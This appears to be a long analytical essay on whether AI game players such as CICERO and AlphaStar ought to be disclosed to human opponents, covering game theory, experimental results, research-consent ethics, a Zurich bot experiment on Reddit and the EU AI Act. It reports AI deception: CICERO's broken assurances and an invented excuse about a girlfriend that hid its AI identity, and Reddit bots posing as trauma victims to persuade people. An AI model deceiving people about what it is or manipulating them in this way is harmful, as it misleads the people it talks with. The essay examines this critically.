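Meta expected people to treat CICERO differently if they knew it was an AI, and DeepMind hid AlphaStar's identity so that its opponents would play as usual. Neither company ran the same test with and without disclosure, so their claim that telling players would have spoiled the measurement is untested. The question can be answered from theory for one kind of game. For the others, the best evidence comes from tests whose players knew more about what they were facing than CICERO's opponents did.

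### What a player can safely announce

Suppose a program raids one of two ports and a person can guard only one. Raiding the northern port earns the program 2 points and raiding the southern port earns it 1, but raiding a guarded port earns nothing. The person loses as many points as the program gains.

| Program's strategy | Points if the person guards north | Points if the person guards south |
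|---|---|---|
| Always raid north | 0 | 2 |
| Always raid south | 1 | 0 |
| Raid north one time in three, otherwise south | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Raid north half the time | 1/2 | 1 |

The one-in-three mixture is the program's equilibrium strategy. The program could announce these odds before the game and still average two thirds of a point, because the person does equally well guarding either port. It only has to hide where the next raid will fall. Raiding each port half the time is less safe. A person who learns those odds will always guard the north and hold the program to an average of half a point, while one who doesn't know them may guard the south and give up a full point on average. Hiding the odds therefore helps only a player who isn't using the equilibrium strategy.

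Telling people that their opponent is a machine reveals much less than publishing the exact odds with which it chooses each action. If publishing those odds can't push an equilibrium player below its guaranteed value, then telling people it is a machine can't either.

The guarantee sets only a minimum score. In a larger game, opponents can also make plain mistakes, such as folding a winning hand, and these raise the program's score above the minimum. People who know they are facing a machine may concentrate harder and make fewer mistakes, or experiment and make more. Disclosure could therefore change the win rate or rating of even a perfect equilibrium player, though it could not make that player lose in the long run.

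### When there is a third player

Suppose three players share three points. Each secretly names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they take 1.5 points each and the third gets nothing. If no two players name each other, everyone gets one point. When all three choose by tossing a coin, each averages one point. This is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing only their own method.

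Suppose one player now wears a badge that says "machine". The two humans can coordinate without talking, because each can name the only other player without a badge. They get 1.5 points each and the machine gets nothing, whichever name it writes down. This is an equilibrium too, since if the machine picks a name by coin toss, a human who named it instead would average only 1.25. The points still add up to three, but the machine has no strategy that guarantees its share.

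Human players might team up against an opponent they know is a machine even if they have nothing against machines, because it stands out. Diplomacy's seven powers start with roughly equal forces, so players look for a reason to attack one neighbour rather than another. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) say they kept players anonymous in a tournament they ran partly because people might try to eliminate the agent together, since targeting it is a simple way to break the symmetry between players.

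### Gaps that informed opponents can look for

Programs for large games only approximate an equilibrium. Researchers measure the shortfall by *exploitability*, which is how much a player could gain by knowing the program's strategy and making the best possible reply. The more exploitable a program is, the more it can lose to opponents who can study it.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested this with DORA, a program that learned entirely by playing against itself. They used a two-player version of Diplomacy in which France faces Austria without messages. They invited several of that version's leading players, who knew they were facing DORA and could practise against it as often as they liked before the official games. DORA won all 13 official games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall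 score was 78%.

The team then trained another program only to beat DORA, whose strategy stayed fixed. The new program won 90.5% of its games, and still won 85.8% when DORA searched for extra moves during play. DORA therefore had serious weaknesses that experts with unlimited practice had not exploited. The new program had an easier task than DORA because it did not have to defend against other opponents, and it could train over far more games than a person has time to play. Knowing that an opponent is a machine gives people a reason to look for repeatable mistakes, as the Libratus professionals did every evening, but does not ensure that they will find them.

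An earlier Meta program, SearchBot, played both people who did not know it was a machine and people who did. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) first had it play 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, again without messages. Its average score was 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for an equal share, and it ranked 17th of 901 players. The researchers acknowledged that this did not show how people might adapt to a program they had come to know. They therefore invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of a program at once.

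The two experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, an older program by another team, and 22.5% against a version of Meta's SearchBot that did not look ahead. They averaged 5.7% against the full SearchBot, which they played last. Each figure comes from 35 games.

Their poor result against SearchBot does not prove that it had few weaknesses. Six copies of one program play alike and coordinate easily, which puts an outsider at a disadvantage. This disadvantage can be large. In the later paper *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, SearchBot scored only 1.1% when it played alone against six copies of DORA, and two separately trained versions of DORA did badly against each other in the same way. Gray and colleagues also trained a program to exploit a fast imitation of SearchBot, and the trained program scored at least 42% against the imitation. The imitation was weaker than the original, so the same method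 would probably have scored lower against SearchBot itself.

### How anonymity entered CICERO's design

In CICERO's case, anonymity was more than a condition of the test. The program relied on it when choosing its moves.

CICERO had to predict what six people would do each turn. A model that only imitates old human games is unreliable for this, partly because it can learn false connections between what people write and how they move. A model that assumes perfect play predicts moves that people would never make. Meta used a compromise called piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, had introduced. It treats each player as maximising

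expected value − λ × divergence from human-like play.

The expected value is how well the player's moves should turn out, given what the others are likely to do. Human-like play, or the *anchor policy*, is the probabilities an imitation model assigns to the player's options. In CICERO these probabilities also depend on the conversation, so a promise to leave a region raises the probability of leaving it.

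The divergence measures how far a player departs from the anchor. It is the average logarithm of the player's probability for each option divided by the anchor's probability, weighted by how often the player chooses that option. It is zero for a player who matches the anchor exactly, and it rises as the player favours moves that people seldom make. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from human habits. A player with a high λ behaves much like people in the archive, while one with a λ near zero plays whatever it expects to do best.

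The best compromise has a simple form. The player chooses each option with a probability proportional to

anchor probability × exp(value/λ).

The value of an option depends on what the other players do, so piKL has to work out all the players' choices together. It starts with a guess, calculates each player's reply to the others, averages those replies into the guess and repeats.

Bakhtin and colleagues extended the method for Diplodocus, Meta's next program for Diplomacy without messages. They replaced the single λ with a range of values, since some players rely more on habit and others calculate more carefully. After the opening turn, Diplodocus treated every player's λ as equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and assumed that the other players did the same. But it chose its own moves using the lowest value. The paper explains this difference by noting that the other players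 do not know the agent's true type. CICERO used a variant of the same method, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that it used a smaller λ to choose its own moves than to predict those of other players.

In an invented example of this mismatch, a neighbour has just attacked a player, who can either retaliate or spend the turn improving their own position. People in this example retaliate 60% of the time, although improving the position is worth slightly more.

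| | Retaliate | Improve position |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected value | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Weight when λ = 0.1: probability × exp(value/λ) | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| CICERO's own rule with λ = 0.003: value + λ × log probability | 0.198 | 0.237 |

Opponents who think they are playing someone with a λ of 0.1 expect retaliation about half the time, because the two weights are almost equal. CICERO always takes the option with the highest total. In this position the total is 0.198 for retaliating and 0.237 for not retaliating, so CICERO never retaliates.

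The neighbour does not know this when deciding whether to attack. Suppose an attack gains the neighbour 0.01 if the victim does not retaliate and loses 0.10 if the victim does. At even odds of retaliation, attacking loses 0.045 on average, so a sensible neighbour holds back. If the neighbour thinks all four of Diplodocus's λ values are equally likely, the expected rate of retaliation drops to about 13%, but attacking still loses a little. Other people's willingness to retaliate therefore protects CICERO, without CICERO using a turn to retaliate. One of CICERO's authors has publicly confirmed that the design has this effect. A person who never retaliated would have the same protection in anonymous games, as long as nobody could recognise them from one game to the next.

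If the neighbour knew which player was CICERO and knew its λ, it would judge the risk of attacking very differently. With a λ of 0.003, the formula predicts retaliation about once in 400,000 cases, so the attack carries almost no risk of retaliation. The same author has said that a program should play differently when its opponents know it is a program. Its model of what others expect should then use the λ it really plays with, which would make its strategy more mixed and harder to exploit.

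A label alone would not give opponents this knowledge, since it would not reveal λ. But it would let them recognize CICERO from one game to the next and notice that it did not retaliate when attacked. Meta therefore had a better technical reason for anonymity than its published explanation suggests, because CICERO's designers had not prepared it to play opponents who could identify it. This also means that CICERO's average score in the league includes whatever it gained from being taken for a human player, and the league's results can't separate that gain from its skill.

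The design works even if players know a program is present, as long as they cannot tell which player it is. Someone who knows that one of six opponents is a machine still has to treat each of them as probably human.

### Games in which players knew an AI was present

Meta's only direct evidence that disclosure would cause trouble came from earlier games without messages, in which some players had tried to find the program in order to attack it. In the supplement to the CICERO paper, Bakhtin and colleagues do not say how many players did this or whether it affected the program's score. They cite *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* for these games, but its main text describes people playing only the two-player version, in which the program is their only opponent. Their description of the games fits the Diplodocus tournament much better.

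Players in that tournament were told that each game included an AI, but not which of the seven players it was. The 62 participants, who came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy, ranged from beginners to experts. They played 200 games, 50 against each of four programs, with five minutes for each turn. This was very probably the Meta Speedboat Tournament. If so, the players must have learned about the AI from somewhere other than the public instructions.

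The organisers also tried to stop players from ganging up. They paid by the hour instead of by results, so nobody could earn more by colluding, and they told players only the odds that a game would end in any given year. These odds were wrong for roughly the first 80 games, because the contractor who ran the tournament was stopping games too early.

| Program | Average score over 50 games | Rank by rating among 43 regular participants |
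|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Two versions of Diplodocus scored nearly twice an equal share even though the players knew that a program was among them. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus outplays the best humans. But if some players spent their time hunting for the program, as Meta feared, this would mostly have lowered its score. The tournament also distinguished these versions from a weaker program, DORA, which had beaten top players in the two-player game. DORA scored slightly below average here because it had never learned how people cooperate.

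Diplodocus, however, did not have to hold conversations. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* is a better guide to how disclosure affects a program that talks, since it tested CICERO itself with players who knew that a computer was taking part.

### CICERO against players who had been warned

The researchers recruited people from Diplomacy forums, Reddit and Discord and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Everyone knew the purpose of the study and could withdraw. Two to four people played in each of 24 games, and copies of CICERO filled the remaining seats. Before each round of negotiation, players entered the moves they were planning. They marked every message they sent as true, false or neither, flagged any message they received that they thought was a lie, and guessed which opponents were machines. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league. CICERO sent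 20,270 of the 27,665 messages.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It would have won about 14 if people and programs had been equally good, because copies of CICERO filled 99 of the 168 seats. The comparison by country is more convincing. With each of the seven powers, CICERO finished with more supply centres on average than people did. The gap was widest for Austria, at 7.9 centres against 1.0, and narrowest for Italy, at 4.1 against 3.9. Warned opponents clearly didn't neutralise CICERO, but they were also in the minority, and a few people cannot gang up on four machines as six could on one.

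The paper concludes that people can reliably identify CICERO once they know that such programs exist. It uses the F-score, which combines the share of a player's accusations that are correct with the share of the machines that the player finds, and a perfect score is 1. Players averaged 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end, and those who had never met CICERO before reached 0.77.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. In a typical game, a person had six opponents, four of them copies of CICERO. A player who accused everyone would find all four machines and be right in four of six accusations, which gives an F-score of 0.8, about the same as the final average. Players may well have been more selective, but the paper does not report precision and recall separately. Players were unsure whether they could identify all the AIs. Of 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that they could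 and 33% disagreed. A test with one CICERO among six people would be harder for the players and would give stronger evidence.

The stronger finding is that people lied to CICERO more often than to each other, and suspected it of lying more often. They told deliberate lies in 273 messages to CICERO and in 45 to other people. The paper divides both numbers by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%, but people wrote to CICERO much more often than to each other. As a share of the messages each kind of opponent received, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to CICERO between two and three times as often. They marked 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies, but only 7.1% of the messages from other people.

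This distrust doesn't match CICERO's behavior. The researchers built a detector that compared the moves players promised with the moves they made. It flagged broken promises to people in 0.76% of CICERO's messages and 1.5% of people's. The detector was rough, and about half of the broken promises it flagged were false alarms, but its results don't suggest that CICERO was the less reliable partner. People were also less willing to take CICERO's advice. They adopted a move they had not been planning after 10.9% of its suggestions, compared with 21.1% of suggestions from other people.

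These results fit Meta's prediction that players would be biased against a known machine, but they do not prove it, because no group in the study played without the warning. CICERO's suggestions may have been worse, or its messages may have sounded insincere enough to put off unsuspecting players too. In more than half of the survey responses, players disagreed with the statement "I enjoy talking with the AIs", and in as many they said they had not been able to make plans with them. To find out how much of this was due to the warning, researchers would have to give it to only some players.

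The study also suggests that losing its partners' goodwill might have hurt CICERO less than one would expect. In another 180 games, played only by copies of CICERO, the researchers let three of the seven copies communicate. Some could use ordinary language, some could send only messages about moves, and others sent random messages from old games. None of this made a statistically significant difference to how many supply centres they won. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres, while the best form of communication added about 0.2 compared with random messages. If CICERO wins mainly by tactics, people who ignore its proposals do it little harm. But games between copies of CICERO can't show how it would cope with people who combine to attack it.

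### Experiments with labelled partners

In laboratory experiments, researchers can keep a partner's moves the same and change only what participants are told about the partner, which separates the effect of the description from the effect of the machine's behaviour. These experiments often use the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

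*Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to two groups. The researchers called the same opponents "Bots" for the informed group and "Players" for the uninformed group, which was thus in much the same position as CICERO's opponents. Both groups saw how many of the opponents had cooperated before making their own choice. As the title indicates, participants still tended to follow the crowd when they knew it consisted of machines.

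The same article summarises earlier studies with mixed results. Sandoval and colleagues found that people cooperated less with robots than with humans in the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. But people reciprocated good or bad treatment from robots as they did from humans. Crandall and colleagues found that bots could reach human levels of cooperation with people in repeated two-player games.

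In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, participants played many rounds with a preprogrammed partner. The researchers presented the partner to some participants as a bot and to others as a person. Some partners chose at random, some always cooperated, some always betrayed, and some played tit for tat, copying the participant's previous move.

When the label was the same, the partner's behavior made a large difference. Compared with a partner who played randomly, one who played tit for tat multiplied the odds that a participant would cooperate by 2.53, which would raise a cooperation rate of 50% to about 72%. A partner who always cooperated multiplied the odds by 2.34, and one who always betrayed multiplied them by 0.56, which would lower a rate of 50% to about 36%. These differences grew over the rounds.

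People evidently respond to how a partner treats them, even when they know or suspect that it is a machine. This suggests that labelling a partner as a machine matters most at the start, before it has shown how it behaves. But the label has more influence in Diplomacy than in a two-player experiment, where a participant must deal with the assigned partner or with nobody. A Diplomacy player with six possible allies and a slight preference for humans can always choose a human, and may never find out how the machine treats an ally. Players also form alliances in the early turns, before they have seen much of each other's behavior.

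### Tests that tell players more

Meta could have disclosed more about CICERO without revealing which player it was. It could have announced before the league that some games would include an AI, asked people to join on that understanding, and identified the accounts after the last game. CICERO's calculations would have remained valid, since the other players still would not have known which opponent was the program.

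Such an announcement gives players who are hunting the AI less information than the Diplodocus tournament did. If every game contains one AI, each of a player's six opponents has a one-in-six chance of being it. If only half the games do, a player who attacks a random opponent on suspicion has a one-in-twelve chance of being right. Messages would help some players guess better than that. Organisers could ask for these guesses privately at the end of each turn, as *More Victories, Less Cooperation* did, and check whether the program did worse against players who had identified it. They could also reduce the reward for hunting by paying players by the hour.

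This design would even improve the test of whether CICERO could pass as human. Players who expect an AI in some of their games will look for one, so if they still can't tell it from the humans, that is much stronger evidence than the league provided. Organisers would need to include games without an AI to count how often players accused a real person.

Researchers could test how much disclosure changes the result by assigning it at random. All players would agree beforehand that they might meet an AI, and the organisers would announce its presence at the start of some games but not others. The effect of the announcement would be the difference in the program's score between the two kinds of game.

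Testing whether this knowledge changes the result takes many games. Diplodocus's score over 50 games had a standard error of 4 percentage points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points for a single game. At that level of variation, an experiment would need about 500 games with opponents who were told and 500 with opponents who were not to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 125 of each. CICERO played only 40 games in total, so Meta could have detected only a very large effect in its league. Two-player games are easier to test because they need only one person at a time, and AlphaStar's roughly 360 games would have been enough for a rough comparison.

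Developers can also test a program anonymously first and then invite experts to attack it openly, as Gray and colleagues did with SearchBot. For a game with alliances, the second test should include games with one program and six informed people, because six copies of the program cooperate too easily with one another. The six people could then combine against the machine, a situation that CICERO's designers did not have in mind.

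Researchers can also blind the judges instead of the players. After the Diplodocus tournament, three experts each reviewed seven games by each of the four programs without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, but they agreed on much less beyond that. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak", though they had seen different games. The first expert also thought the program's reasons for changing alliances were predictable enough to exploit. Opponents could hardly have noticed this weakness while they did not know which player was the program.

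## Was it acceptable to leave players unaware?

Meta could have tested CICERO more openly, which matters ethically as well as technically. The usual standards sometimes allow researchers to withhold information from the people they study, depending partly on whether a more open method would have worked.

Two American standards help in judging this, although neither necessarily bound the companies. The American Psychological Association's (APA) ethics code applies to psychologists. The Common Rule, a federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), covers research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Its current version generally took effect in January 2019, before both AlphaStar's ladder test and CICERO's league.

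### When researchers may withhold information

Under the APA code, psychologists may deceive participants only if the value of the study justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong calls this a moderate position and contrasts it with Baumrind's 1985 argument that deception makes participants distrustful and damages researchers' reputation.

For informed consent, the Common Rule requires investigators to tell people beforehand that they are taking part in research, what it is for and what it involves, and that they may refuse or leave without penalty. Only an institutional review board, which must include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution, can waive or alter this requirement. To do so, the board must find, among other things, that the study carries no more than *minimal risk*, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily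 meet in daily life or in routine examinations.

A third possibility is *authorised deception*, in which participants agree beforehand to be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purpose of the research. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless studies of consenting adults, and gives playing an online game as an example. If the study deceives participants, the exemption applies only when they have authorised the deception.

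HHS (2017), the US health department, published an advisory committee's examples of what the exemption does and does not cover. Researchers may use it if they invite diners to fill in a survey, warn them that some aspects of the study will stay secret until the end, and then compare two tipping policies. They may not use it if they change the timing of a pedestrian crossing and film the people who cross, because those people have not agreed to take part.

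| | APA code on deception | Waiver of consent by a board | Authorised deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | No physical pain or severe distress expected | No more than minimal | Brief, harmless, and no reason to expect offence or embarrassment |
| Necessity | Study's value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible | Study not practicable without the waiver | No separate condition |
| Before the study | Researchers may deceive | Researchers may omit the consent procedure | Participants agree to be unaware or misled |
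| After the study | Explanation by the end of data collection at the latest, and a right to withdraw data | Further information whenever appropriate | Debriefing advisable |

The Common Rule treats participants who are unaware in the same way as those who are misled, even if an "omission", as Meta's team called its own silence, may seem milder than deception. Meta was also relying on a false belief, since the test of whether CICERO could pass as human worked only if players thought it was human.

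### How the two tests measure up

Both tests probably meet the condition on risk. CICERO's opponents were playing a game they had chosen, and AlphaStar's had been warned that they could lose rating points. Offensive messages were a small additional risk in Diplomacy. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages from CICERO's first 15 official games, the filter for rude language caught four. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions stopped most bad behaviour but not all.

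Telling people the truth afterwards can also harm them. HHS's committee considered a simulated dating app in which every student is rejected by someone who secretly works for the researchers. It refused this study the exemption even though the students had authorised the deception, partly because learning the truth might humiliate them. Betrayal in Diplomacy is much less personal, but a player could still feel foolish after learning that a trusted ally was a program. None of CICERO's opponents is on record as feeling this way.

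It is harder for Meta to show that leaving players unaware was necessary, since it could have announced that some games would include an AI and still hidden which player it was. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed*, a favourable blog post by cbrew, suggested repeating the study with an explicit alert. Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, had told cbrew that in the team's internal games, the AI was sometimes surprisingly hard to spot even for people who knew what clues to look for. Meta therefore had some reason to think that an announced test could work.

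Asking the players would also have been easy. They had joined an organised league, and the man who recruited many of them was on the research team. Blizzard asked players across its whole European service with a pop-up window. Meta might have lost a few participants, and others might have tried to identify the AI, which would have made the results harder to interpret. These are real drawbacks, but they fall well short of making the study impracticable.

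AlphaStar's test comes close to authorised deception, because players opted in knowing that Blizzard would not tell them when they faced the program. According to HHS, the agreement must be meaningful but does not require a formal consent form. People who know that researchers will collect data while they do a computer task may count as having agreed if they go ahead. But the exemption covers only adults, and clicking an opt-in button in a video game does not establish a player's age.

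webDiplomacy's general notice does not go as far. The committee expects people to agree to the specific intervention and to be knowing participants in research, and the notice did not tell players that this league was a study. CICERO's test would also have struggled to count as brief, which the committee takes to mean a few hours on a single day. The results that Bakhtin and colleagues list for each player show that 45 of the 82 opponents played CICERO more than once. Two of them played it 11 times, which at just under two hours a game could have taken more than 20 hours.

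Meta's debriefing after the experiments roughly meets the final deadline in the APA's code, although the code prefers an explanation as soon as each person has finished. The code lets researchers wait for scientific reasons, and Meta had one, because players who knew would have told others. But the delay meant those 45 people could not decide after their first game whether they wanted to play against the AI again. Blizzard did not promise AlphaStar's opponents an individual debriefing, whereas the diners in HHS's example are told what the researchers were hiding.

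Neither project seems to have offered a full right to withdraw data. Meta asked players for permission to publish their conversations, much as the APA lets psychologists who have deceived people ask during the debriefing for permission to use a recording. But the published results include every opponent's average score, without names, whether or not they agreed to publication. StarCraft players could opt out of future matches against AlphaStar, but they could hardly ask DeepMind to discard a past match without knowing which one had been against AlphaStar.

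Meta would have found withdrawals awkward in a seven-player game. Each opponent played about three games on average, so if four people had withdrawn, Meta would have lost up to 12 of the 40 games. People who had lost badly might also have been the most likely to withdraw, which would have biased the score. These are good reasons to ask people before they play, but they do not justify ignoring their right to withdraw afterwards.

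Bakhtin and colleagues open their supplement with a section on ethics that covers privacy, offensive language, bias, manipulation and disclosure. It explains why the team didn't tell players but names no ethics board, so readers can't tell whether anyone independent weighed those reasons. This gap matters because researchers cannot grant themselves a waiver under the Common Rule. AlphaStar's known safeguards are the opt-in button and the privacy notice, which don't show whether a board reviewed the test.

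### Accepting lies about moves

Meta could fairly reply that rules meant to protect patients and laboratory subjects poorly suit a board game. Nobody in the league risked money or health, and the players got the game they had come for, against capable opponents who talked to them. The site had told its users that it took part in AI research. cbrew wrote that the site's terms of service also warned players that they might face a program.

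Diplomacy players also expect their opponents to lie, and CICERO's opponents had joined an anonymous league. Meta eventually told all of them the truth and asked them before publishing their conversations. Few psychology experiments use such mild deception. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong makes the general point that not all deception is equally bad, and gives Stanley Milgram's study, which caused participants severe psychological stress, as the other extreme.

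The research also had some public value, because software that negotiates could be used to cheat people, and society would do better to learn how persuasive it is from a board game than from widespread fraud. Bakhtin and colleagues note that the same ability could be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them of money. They mention laws that make bots identify themselves in commercial and political uses as one protection, and call for more research before anyone deploys such systems. In their view, any manipulation by CICERO was limited to plans in a game.

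This is a good defence against the charge of harm, but it is weaker on consent because it treats two kinds of lie as one. Someone who promises to stay out of Burgundy and then marches in is playing Diplomacy, and every player knows to allow for it. But people join a game on an understanding of who or what is playing. Poker players who accept bluffing have not thereby accepted a hidden program as an opponent. The league's anonymity does not settle the matter either, because the players' agreement not to know which person they were facing is different from agreeing that they might not be facing a person.

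The general notice does not count as the players' agreement, because even a careful reader could have acted on it only by guessing which games it covered or leaving the site.

*Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research* argues that deception matters even when nobody gets hurt. People generally know their own preferences best, so the more others steer them by deception, the likelier they are to do something they would not have chosen. The paper also quotes a rule that psychologists never deceive participants about "significant aspects that would affect their willingness" to take part. The APA's current rule on deception has no such clause, but the quoted rule is a sensible test here.

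Some players care whether they face a machine. At least one StarCraft player turned down the AlphaStar test because he preferred human opponents, but anyone in the Diplomacy league who felt the same had no such choice. Assuming that most players would have agreed doesn't justify Meta's decision not to ask, because in that case Meta would have lost very little by asking. If many would have refused, Meta overrode a real preference.

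The players gave effort as well as time. Over an evening of Diplomacy, people work out what an ally is like, forgive broken promises, or keep their own promises to their disadvantage, partly because they think someone is there to appreciate it. A debriefing corrects that mistake but cannot give back the effort. It may also leave them less trusting in the next anonymous league, in which case Baumrind's objection would concern that league's organisers as well as researchers.

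The defence therefore answers the objection about harm but not the one about consent. The wrong to CICERO's players was small, but Meta could have avoided it with a few sentences at sign-up.

### Did CICERO also deceive its allies?

Park and colleagues accuse CICERO of deceiving the players it negotiated with. Its broken promises are a separate issue from Meta's secrecy about its presence in the games, and players could object to either one alone.

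The developers defended CICERO by pointing to what it was planning when it sent a message. One of them, signing as AM from the MetaAI_Official account, said in *We're the Meta AI research team behind CICERO* that the best players lie very rarely because lying destroys trust. CICERO therefore looked for plans that could also benefit its partner, and talked about those. Andrew Goff added that the team could see CICERO "meant" its messages when it sent them.

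Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically gives others false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not its statements are sincere. A promise that CICERO planned to keep but abandoned minutes later can meet this definition if such reversals are a regular part of how it wins. The two sides can therefore agree about what happened in a game and still disagree about whether it was deception.

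CICERO's design gives each side some support. A program meant to lie would be unlikely to have a filter that checked its messages against its planned moves. But on a set of messages labelled by experts, that filter removed only about 65% of those that contradicted the plan. Bakhtin and colleagues also describe a second filter, which selected messages expected to influence the partner in ways that helped CICERO. CICERO could therefore be honest about its own plans and still choose what to mention for its effect on the partner.

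The fast format created another problem. To keep up, Meta ran each of CICERO's conversations on its own machine, and these machines worked independently. Each one reacted immediately only to the player it was writing to, so its messages could rely on slightly outdated information about CICERO's other conversations. This may be how CICERO came to give two rivals incompatible assurances without any part of the program planning the contradiction. Whether it was planned would have made little difference to the player who relied on the wrong assurance.

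"It does not intentionally lie" is thus a fair description of how Meta built CICERO, but a poor guide to how far an ally could rely on it. That unreliability is not very objectionable in Diplomacy, since the rules permit broken promises. If Park and colleagues are right, Meta described CICERO too generously, but in negotiations the program did nothing to its opponents that a human player could not have done. The message about a girlfriend belongs with the complaint about identity, because it helped to conceal that CICERO was an AI.

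### The accounts on r/changemyview

The public showed little anger when it learned that CICERO was an AI, but a great deal over a later study of undisclosed AI, even though the researchers in both cases gave much the same reason for their secrecy.

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. A University of Zurich team wanted to know whether language models could change people's minds there. The researchers said they had created 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports that these accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over several months.

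Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The models also adapted their arguments to what users had previously written on Reddit, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*. The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after the study had ended, to begin a "debrief".

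The moderators told the forum's 3.8 million members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Their post, described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), included a statement from the researchers, who had asked to remain anonymous. The researchers wrote that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify doing so.

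Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators called the study "psychological manipulation". They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers, especially those who asked first, but that this team had not asked and had manipulated members instead of just observing them. The moderator also objected to the false identities, which they thought broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation.

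Outside researchers also criticized the study. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on people believing they are arguing with other people.

The university at first defended the project. An ethics commission replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, so it thought suppressing them would be disproportionate, and it said it had no power to block publication anyway. Reddit then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*), and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said that it was considering legal action. By that point the university had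 changed its position. It told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

Secrecy alone cannot explain why people reacted so differently. AlphaGo's opponents on the Go servers seem to have had no warning that they might face it, yet they mostly responded with admiration. A lack of ethical review cannot explain the difference either, because the Zurich team had its university's approval.

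Permission from the host probably mattered more. webDiplomacy gave Meta data and a way to connect CICERO to its games, so the people who ran the site had accepted AI research there, even though the players had not agreed to this study. In the Zurich case, the moderators had a rule against AI comments and discovered that researchers had knowingly broken it. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report, citing the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that the team could have asked the forum in general terms whether it would accept deceptive posts for research. The commenter expected the forum to refuse, but said this is never a reason not to ask.

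The Reddit accounts also dealt with more serious subjects. They offered invented suffering as evidence to change what people believed about real and sometimes painful questions, whereas CICERO tried to influence where people moved their fleets, and the effects ended with the game. A Reddit member who deferred to a supposed rape victim out of respect for her experience had a stronger grievance than a Diplomacy player who accepted CICERO's excuse about a phone call.

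The news also reached people in different ways. Meta told 82 players itself and then announced a scientific success. Reddit's users heard from angry moderators, whose post drew some 1,500 comments, and any of the forum's millions of members could wonder whether they had argued with one of the AI accounts. Meta had announced CICERO eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people had met a machine that could hold a convincing conversation. By 2025 such machines were common and a much greater threat to a forum for honest argument, so its members had more reason to worry.

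## Would the same tests be allowed today?

The ethics standards in the previous section may not have bound Meta or DeepMind. Since their tests, the European Union has passed a law requiring that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, and some American states have passed narrower laws. A developer could probably still repeat the CICERO and AlphaStar tests without identifying the program, but in the EU it would have to rely on a scientific research exemption whose limits are unsettled. The poker trials would be easier to repeat, because the professionals knew they were playing a machine.

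### The European duty to inform

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, requires providers to design any system intended to interact directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", in the wording of the European Commission's consolidated text. A *provider* is roughly the organisation that develops a system and brings it to market or into use under its own name. The only exceptions are cases where a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AI, and certain systems that the law authorises for dealing with crime.

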